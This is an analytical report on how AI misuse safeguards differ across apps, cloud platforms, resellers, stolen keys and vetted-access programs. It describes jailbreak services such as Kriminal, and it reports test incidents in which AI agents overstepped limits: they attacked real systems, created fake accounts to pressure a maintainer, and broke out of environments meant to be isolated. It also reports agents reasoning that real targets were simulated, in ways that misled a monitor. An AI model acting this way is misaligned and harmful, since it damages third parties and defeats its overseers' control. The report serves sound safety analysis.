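When Microsoft hosts a model from its catalog for a customer, it filters four categories of content by default: hate and unfairness, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Customers can configure these filters. None of the categories specifically covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, which have been the main targets of the closed models' strictest classifiers. Microsoft doesn't share prompts with the model's maker, so the maker can't check them for misuse. Microsoft tells customers that it hasn't evaluated open models from outside sources such as the Hugging Face hub, and that customers should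 test those models for risks themselves.

### One request through three channels

Suppose the attacker from the earlier example asks Fable 5 for ransomware in Anthropic's app. His request has to get past both the live classifiers and the model's refusal training. Anthropic has an account in his name, keeps the exchange and can ban him personally, whether or not the attack works.

He then tries a coding assistant that another company has built on Fable 5 through Bedrock. The deployer asks only for an email address and has instructed the model to help programmers. If the deployer has turned on Bedrock's optional filters, they check the request too. Anthropic says its live classifiers also apply here, and the refusal training is the same, so he is about as likely to be refused as he was in the app. AWS keeps the exchange for up to 30 days, unless the deployer qualifies for zero retention, and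 a reviewer there may find that the deployer's account sent something alarming. Follow-up is slower than in the app because AWS has to contact the deployer, which then has to work out which user sent it.

Finally, he opens his own AWS account and sends the request to gpt-oss-120b. As the customer, he now controls the optional filters, and he leaves them off. AWS may still run automated abuse detection and could suspend him, but the retention rules that cover OpenAI's closed models don't apply. Refusal training is the only safeguard certain to apply before he gets an answer, and he can try again if the model refuses.

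### The weakest channel

Suppose a model is available in three channels. Defeating the safeguards takes 200 hours of work in two of them and 5 hours in the third. An attacker who can choose freely needs 5 hours. In general, if the channels take *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ hours, his cost is

*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

The average here is 135 hours, but an attacker who picks the weakest channel needs only 5. That doesn't change if the developer doubles the protection in both strong channels to 400 hours. Raising the weak channel to 50 hours would make the attack take ten times as long.

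The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand which channel is weak. If he tries the channels in random order and moves on from each one that hasn't worked after five hours, he succeeds after 5, 10 or 15 hours, or 10 on average.

An extra layer can only make an attack harder, because attackers have to pass every layer, but an extra channel can only make it easier, because they have to get through only one. Layers therefore protect better when they fail on different requests, while channels are safer when they fail on the same ones.

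In 2025, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. If each of three channels is vulnerable to such a jailbreak on 10% of days, and those days are independent across channels, at least one channel is vulnerable on 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of days. If all three use the same classifiers and receive fixes together, they are vulnerable on the same days and the total stays at 10%.

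The minimum can overstate the risk when the channels offer different models. If the 5-hour channel offers a weak open model and the 200-hour channels offer Fable 5, the attacker gets in quickly but receives less useful help. This may not matter for a simple fraud, but the weak model may be no substitute in a project that only the strongest models can assist with. The argument is strongest when every channel offers the same model.

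Getting into a channel can also take time. Customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms must answer questions about their company and intended use before they can use Fable 5 there. If an attacker needed 100 hours to set up a convincing company, the 5-hour channel would take him 105 hours. He may be unable to get into a channel open only to a few vetted organizations, even if its classifiers are weak.

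A jailbreak that takes five hours to find may also work only temporarily. In Anthropic's public challenge, even people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. If the company behind the weak channel fixes every jailbreak within a week, and each new one takes 5 hours, a 12-week project takes 60 hours. That is still far less than 200 hours, but each new attempt is another chance for the attacker to get caught. In a channel with weak classifiers and good log review, the risk of a ban may deter an attacker more than the time required.

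A jailbroken model may give worse answers than one without safeguards. Anthropic graded successful jailbreaks from the challenge by how many relevant details the answers contained. The answers averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a version of the model without safeguards. Some of this gap arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a patient attacker could probably have got more detail.

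Many people who misuse AI don't compare channels. Someone who asks for something harmful on impulse uses the app already on his phone, so the protection in that app matters more for him than the protection on the weakest channel. The weakest channel matters more for a determined attacker, who is also the most likely to carry out a long project.

The formula can even understate the danger from that attacker, because it treats the channels as separate. If the weak channel has the same model and classifiers as the others but keeps no logs, he can develop a jailbreak there without risking a ban and then use it in the better-guarded channels. The 200 hours measured in those channels would no longer apply to him.

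## Resellers and stolen accounts

Illicit resellers open accounts with AI developers or cloud platforms under false details, or steal other customers' accounts, and pass their own customers' requests through them. The developer can identify the account, but the person using it may be someone the developer has never heard of or has already banned. Unlike a cloud company, an illicit reseller that finds an attacker among its customers has good reason to keep him, because he is paying for the service.

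### What a reseller's account hides

If the reseller is honest about what it sells, the request still reaches the real model, so refusal training and live classifiers work as usual. But the reseller defeats the safeguards that depend on knowing who sent the request.

When the developer bans a reseller's account, the attacker using it carries on as soon as the reseller moves its customers to another account. Someone the developer has already banned can also return through a reseller without using a new name.

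Location limits fail for a similar reason. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic also forbids sales in some regions. A developer can check a request's network address and the payment card's country, but the address and card may both belong to the reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list these limits, high prices and payment barriers as reasons people use unofficial services. Many of the users they found are academic researchers, whose harmless requests make an attacker's harder to spot.

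Resellers also make it harder to detect misuse that is spread over many requests. Suppose an attacker sends 60 suspicious questions through a reseller that distributes its traffic at random over 200 accounts, so that each account receives an average of 0.3 of his questions. If the developer suspends any account that sends five suspicious requests, his questions alone have only about a 0.3% chance of triggering a suspension. If he had used a single account of his own, the fifth question would have triggered one. The rule still works against a reseller whose customers are mostly attackers, because their suspicious requests accumulate on the same accounts.

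A thief who uses a stolen account also benefits from its owner's good record. GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses more requests from users with a bad record, so it would treat the thief as it treats the owner. If the owner had arranged for the platform to keep no logs, the platform wouldn't log the thief's requests either.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers got around this by using commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other models. One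 proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which an ordinary business could easily send. The account checks and location limits had failed, and classifiers for weapons or hacking could do little because a request to solve a programming problem is harmless in itself. Anthropic saw the misuse only when it compared accounts and found signs that they belonged together, such as shared network addresses. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same actors. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, MiniMax's, while it was still running, and afterwards built new detection tools and tightened its account checks.

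Reviewing logs across accounts therefore worked, but only after the accounts had received millions of answers. It would probably work less well against one person asking 60 questions about a weapon, because so few questions leave much less of a pattern to find.

### Stolen keys on Microsoft's cloud

An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to a service, so anyone who obtains it can send requests as that customer. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court, alleging that they had used stolen keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models.

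Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Some members also had tools for using other companies' AI services, and one had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, divided the work. Some members wrote the software, others adapted it and sold access at several prices, and their customers made the images. The group had collected the credentials from public sources where they were exposed.

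The number of people involved is uncertain. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one of the group's services had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspects that several such emails came from group members trying to shift the blame.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on, as Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) also records. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and was preparing referrals to law enforcement in several countries. Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group's service and set some members against one another, but did not claim to have ended the abuse.

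The account check failed first because it is designed to accept any valid key, even a stolen one. The group's software then got around enough of the content safeguards to produce the images. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data of its image model, DALL·E, and filtered requests, and Microsoft had added further protections.

Microsoft also accuses three users of gaining unlawful access, though they do not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. A content filter could not have caught them. Monitoring each account's behavior might have, if a key that a firm normally used to summarize documents was suddenly used from another country to make pictures. The customer might also have noticed unexpected charges on its bill.

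### Kriminal

Kriminal is a chatbot service that advertises to criminals and promises to answer everything. It operated openly on the web, with a free plan and paid plans from $12.99 to $99 a month. It claimed not to be a jailbroken version of someone else's model, but in August 2026 ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, reported that it was. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes how the service rented its AI from ordinary suppliers and added instructions for the models to ignore their restrictions.

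The researchers identified the model in two ways. They first examined the code that Kriminal's website sent to every visitor's browser. The code contained a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where Kriminal's operators paid for credit. xAI's Grok was listed as the main model for all chats and automated tasks. Models from Mistral and Meta came through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models, so Kriminal was reselling access to these that it had bought from another intermediary. The researchers then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its underlying model, and it answered that it was Grok 4, built by xAI.

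The service also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents. The code did not show how Kriminal obtained it, and SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the chatbot's answers, which had confirmed the use of Grok, did not confirm the use of Claude.

The operators controlled both the code and the chatbot's instructions, so the two are not the independent confirmation of the Grok finding that SecureWorld takes them to be. ThreatDown calls the chatbot's answer suggestive, not proof. The answer also indicated a different version from the code, which listed variants of Grok 3. The supplier list is better evidence, because the operators had no obvious reason to invent billing links that contradicted their own advertising. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports a similar earlier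 finding by the security company Cato Networks, that tools sold on hacking forums probably ran on models from xAI and Mistral.

Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If these unverified figures are right, users had sent about eight messages each on average, which is very few for a product that ThreatDown calls one of the most popular of its kind. ThreatDown's article also includes no measurement of how often the added instructions got Grok to answer harmful requests. The instructions could have been worth $12.99 even if they sometimes failed, and FAR.AI had reliably jailbroken Grok 4.5 for under $300 the month before.

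xAI's rules clearly forbid the service. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that Grok's acceptable use policy, updated five days before ThreatDown published, bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. On the day of publication, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal.

xAI's account check failed because Kriminal's operators could buy access, and the model's refusal training failed to the extent that the jailbreak worked. Log review could still have caught the service. Kriminal added the same block of text to every request, so if xAI kept logs, one search for that text could have found the account and every customer's messages. The operators could have reworded the text to avoid later searches, but only after xAI had found them once.

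ThreatDown is more pessimistic, arguing that no single company could act on the whole operation. Cloudflare, which carried the site's traffic, could not tell what the traffic was for, and the payment company could not tell what customers were buying. That is true of those two, but xAI received the requests themselves and could have cut off Kriminal's main model without knowing about the rest of the operation. The harder problem is that Kriminal already had several other models it could switch to.

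### Cheap access for cyberattacks

Kriminal was one of many such services. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, a company that makes login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, offered recent Claude models at a discount and said it paid for them with the free credits that cloud platforms give new customers. Its operator could read every customer's prompts and link them to the person who sent them, which Anthropic and the cloud company could not do, but had no wish to report anyone. The checks on new accounts had failed, though a platform might still catch such a scheme by noticing that many new accounts share payment details or behave alike.

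*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen API keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. This makes the theft more serious than when people mostly typed their requests, because an automated tool can use up a lot of paid access while unattended. It should also make the theft easier to notice, since the victim pays for every request.

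In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used automated frameworks that security professionals had developed to test defenses, and ran them on cheap open models or on access from what the agency called "illegal API resellers". The combination made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

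The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and it considered the AI agents' tools no more capable than those of a typical attacker. Good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks were easy to detect because they made so much noise, although the agency warned that future ones might be quieter.

An attack can do damage without being novel. If trying a thousand poorly protected companies used to take a month and now takes a day, old weaknesses that nobody had got round to exploiting become dangerous. But the NCSC's account means that the victims' own defenses could usually have stopped an attack after the developer's account checks had failed. Unlike the developer's defenses, the victims' defenses work the same way whichever model the attacker uses.

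It is unclear how much closing the resellers would achieve. Martin's article does not give the share of attackers who used resold access or the share who used open models. Open models are easy to find. SiliconANGLE cites ThreatDown's count of 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers label them uncensored or something similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. An attacker who lost access through a reseller could switch to one of these, though it would probably be less capable.

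### Unofficial APIs that serve a different model

A reseller's customers cannot easily check what they are buying. Zhang and colleagues tested this for "shadow APIs", their term for services that claim to provide a developer's model through an undocumented route and sell access on the reseller's own credentials.

The researchers first looked at papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects whose published code used a language model's API, and 21 of these (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then traced those services to other projects and identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

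From September to December 2025, the team tested the same eight models on three popular services, for a total of 24 combinations. It used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model chosen questions and compares the answers with a library of answers from known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the model matched but its answers differed substantially from the official ones.

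| Advertised model | Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of the same model | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
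| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |

Only six of the 11 cases behind the 46% figure look like resellers cheating their customers with a worse model, so the figure overstates how often that happens. In four others, the customer seems to have received a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which may be due to carelessness or to what the reseller had available.

To check the tool, Zhang and colleagues set up six services, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. The tool wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone are very unlikely to explain the 11 failures. A match shows only that a service's model resembles one in the library, and the true model could be one that the library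 does not contain. The team does not extend its results to the 14 services it didn't test.

Even a model with the correct fingerprint did not always behave normally. All three services appeared to provide the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them it answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers saved money by reducing how long the model could reason. Paying full price did not guarantee the right model either, since one service charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B.

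The team then measured safety by trying four known jailbreak methods on two standard sets of harmful requests. A second model graded how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1. With one method, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three resellers, so a researcher who used a reseller could conclude that Google's model was safer than it is. The lower score may reflect worse answers more than firmer refusals. With another method, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller, which is double but still close to zero.

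When a reseller substitutes another model, the original developer's safety claims don't apply to what the customer is using. If a clinic buys "GPT-5" from a reseller and its software receives GLM-4-9B, the clinic is not protected by OpenAI's refusal training, classifiers or log review. OpenAI cannot fix this because the requests never reach it. The clinic could run a fingerprint test before buying, but would have to keep repeating it because the reseller can switch models at any time. Published jailbreak studies that used a shadow API may also have measured the safeguards of a different model, or of the right model with altered settings.

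A reseller that substitutes a weaker model for the one it advertises can accidentally reduce misuse. An attacker who pays for GPT-5 and receives a small open model gets something he could have downloaded for free, and it will help him less with a difficult project. The resellers that matter most to a developer are therefore the honest ones, whose customers receive its strongest model.

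## Versions with fewer safeguards for vetted users and testers

A stolen or resold account is more useful to an attacker if the developer has already switched off some of its safeguards. Developers do this for some customers and testers, because safeguards strict enough to stop an attacker also stop people who do similar work for good reasons.

### What strict safeguards cost defenders and researchers

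According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use those models to review code or fix known flaws. But Claude may refuse to help a hospital's security staff take apart captured ransomware or confirm that an attacker could exploit a weakness. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wouldn't discuss a worm (a program that spreads by itself) with a writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) who was studying it, even though the worm targeted Claude Code.

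Defenders complain that these blocks slow them down while attackers use other models. Some attackers described by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in November were running cheap open models, which Anthropic's classifiers can't affect. If an open model can do a task, blocking that task on Claude slows defenders but barely hinders attackers. The complaint is weaker for tasks that only the strongest models can do, and one writer's experience isn't enough to estimate how much time defenders lose overall.

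Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Instead, it gave its Mythos model to a small group of organizations that protect critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this gave the organizations time to fix weaknesses before attackers had comparable models. Everyone benefits when such a group repairs widely used software, but a hospital outside the program still can't use the model on its own network.

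Biologists have the same problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Later that month, Anthropic said Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use Anthropic's weaker Opus models.

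Evaluators need the safeguards off so they can measure what the model itself can do. If a classifier blocks most of the model's attempts at a hacking exercise, the result mainly measures the classifier. The developer also needs to know what an attacker would gain by getting past the classifier.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's main approach is to offer the same model in two versions at the same price, Fable 5.2 for everyone and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two directly on only one test, a set of scientific research tasks on which Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The safeguards account for this small difference. Anthropic lists only the Mythos scores for the cybersecurity and protein-design tests, where the safeguards would intervene much more.

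Life scientists and security staff apply for Mythos through separate verification programs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers for security work. The higher tiers allow penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
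| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main checks | Identity, description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems; review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a paid plan, a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations give their business registration number, and applicants for the higher tiers add evidence such as a testing accreditation. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, but it relies on organizations' own attestations about their security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks on staff.

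Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel an organization to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Even a good check when a user applies can't detect an employee who turns malicious later or a thief who later takes over the account. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a danger in one of these ways, independently of the others. The chance that at least one user does so in a given year is about 2.5% in a group of 25, 7% in a group of 75 and 63% in a group of 1,000. Anthropic therefore has good reason to limit the number of users most tightly in the tier with the fewest restrictions. Defense Access has no such limit, but it keeps more of the cyber safeguards.

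Several rules address the account theft and reselling that defeat ordinary account checks. Organizations with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 they can't use API keys at all, so a thief who finds an old one won't be able to use it. Approved organizations need separate permission to serve customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

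### What remains after approval

Approval removes only some of the cyber safeguards. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and the biology safeguards stay on. The attacker who wants ransomware would still be breaking the rules if he got Mythos through a false application. The safeguards left in his tier, the model's refusal training and the review of his logs might still stop him.

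Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the cyber program, except that customers who already have an exemption can keep it for internal use. By default, Anthropic also requires human review of automated warnings.

Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review the program requires, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those exempt from retention. As a result, a rule meant to ensure monitoring limits the program on Bedrock to customers whose traffic nobody stores. Anthropic presumably looked closely at those customers before exempting them, but an exemption doesn't protect a customer's account from being stolen.

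Anthropic can also give defenders the model's results without access to the model. It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer the model. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes, and other companies are building similar products. The user can't ask Mythos for an attack, but a list of weaknesses would also help someone who planned to exploit them, so Anthropic still needs some assurance that customers scan only code they are entitled to test.

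### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI also has a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in both programs, calls them similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. When selecting institutions, OpenAI considers their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

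Both companies therefore make up for the missing safeguards in much the same way, by knowing who their customers are. Unlike Anthropic's cyber program, OpenAI's biology program has no route for researchers working alone.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares Anthropic's program to the identity checks that US law requires of banks. The comparison fits misuse, because banks also worry about what their customers intend. It doesn't cover a model that causes harm its user never asked for, which happened to one of the most thoroughly vetted users any developer has.

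### The UK Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute uses "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what models can do, including when an attacker uses them. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Each agent had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, on a simulated network.

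On July 28, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The other models combined did so in one of their 79 runs.

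In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

With the classifiers off and the network open, little protection remained. The model's training failed to restrain it, and AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm only after data had left. A maintainer who had no part in the test used their own judgment to stop the malicious code.

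The software developer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI partly agreed, saying in a statement quoted by The Record that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree" but that it had not anticipated the severity. Open internet access explains how the model could reach the maintainer, but not why it was willing to deceive them.

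To investigate that, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced problems. The team recommends that evaluators count harmful behavior as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning says everything is simulated. This seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse anything it did in a test by calling the test unreal.

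Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have recognized that they were being evaluated, in which case they might behave worse with real users.

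AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments have to prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and it has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. It also said that its test conditions didn't reflect how customers use Mythos 5. But those customers also had a version without the cyber classifiers, so the test is a better guide to Mythos's risks than to Fable's.

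In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. If so, the testers who had exposed the problem in the previous Mythos model did not check the next one before its release.

### Tests that were meant to be isolated

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests that they believed were sealed off.

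On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. TechSpot reports that they also compromised accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and on July 30 Anthropic reported the first three of the four incidents it eventually found. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic published a fuller account in September.

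| Model | Consequences | Response to signs that the targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Insisted that everything was simulated and continued |
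| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems | Eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic assumed that nothing in these tests could touch the outside world, so it ran the models without classifiers and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its instructions also gave the models a reason to treat whatever they found as fictional. When the assumption proved false, all of these decisions became dangerous together, which makes this a common-cause failure. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The victims' defenses didn't make up for this; the two organizations that Anthropic had reached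 by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

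The fact that the research model stopped is less reassuring than it seemed in July, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always correctly wrote that the environment was simulated before they took the harmful action, so the 30% rate is hard to apply to real systems.

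Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. A new monitor that reviews the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated also misled the monitor.

### Remedies for misuse and for the model's own actions

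A malicious person and a reckless model can produce the same harmful action, such as an attack on a real company. A classifier that blocks the attack works regardless of which one started it, so removing the classifier exposes the system to both dangers.

Vetting replaces the classifier only as a protection against misuse. Identity checks, limits on the number of users, and bans help keep the model from people with bad intentions. None of them would have helped in July, because AISI and Anthropic's own testers did not intend to attack anyone. The remedies for a model's own actions are better training, isolation, and monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

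Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another. Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than say that it has no access. If the network is misconfigured, the ban still applies, but a model told that it has no access may treat real systems as fictional. A monitor given the limits of the exercise should end any run that goes beyond them.

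Isolation is harder for paying customers. A penetration tester has to reach the client's real systems, so the model can't work in a sealed environment. Anthropic considers the behavior from these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. But users with Red Team Access do tell it to attack systems, so it has to distinguish authorized targets from neighboring systems. Anthropic requires these users' organizations to attest that they control outgoing network connections. Such controls can limit the damage from a malicious employee as well as from a model that exceeds its instructions. In August, Anthropic said it was also developing practices for Mythos 5 customers similar to those for testers.

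## How developers can keep safeguards equal across channels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in effect from May 2025 until February 2026, included a rule about models running where the company's usual safeguards might be missing. The policy set conditions for releasing any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

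### Three clauses in the 2025 policy

Such a model had to meet seven criteria, including defense in depth. That criterion didn't fix the number of layers or require them to differ, so layers with the same weaknesses could have satisfied it. A non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, was more specific, with four layers: access controls, live classifiers, slower monitoring of finished answers, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. It also listed consistency across platforms among the problems that needed more research.

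A second clause allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic first had to set criteria for doing so, then show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Examples of such controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and a plan for incidents.

The third clause required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above" even when a partner's environment had different safeguards. Partners could therefore use different methods if the result met the same criteria. For example, a cloud company could have its own staff review logs, as long as the whole arrangement still withstood persistent attackers. But the clause required only a document, which Anthropic wrote itself.

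### What the 2026 version kept

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

| Subject | May 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | A series of layers, each catching what others miss | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, with red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence |
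| Trusted users | Criteria for access, and proof of equivalent assurance | Access controls for users exempt from the classifiers |
| Partners' environments | A documented case that the criteria are met | No clause |
| Contracts with partners | A designated officer reviews major ones | The same |

The new wording on classifiers is more concrete than the old clause, but it sets the early 2025 design as the minimum, and Anthropic has since improved on that design. The policy no longer includes the general requirement for defense in depth or the requirement to make a case for each partner's environment.

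Anthropic says that lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" for future models, and that it would rather specify what a developer has to argue. Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. These are reasonable grounds for rewriting the rules on future models, but they don't explain dropping the clause on partners, since Anthropic also reports that it had implemented this set of safeguards at reasonable cost.

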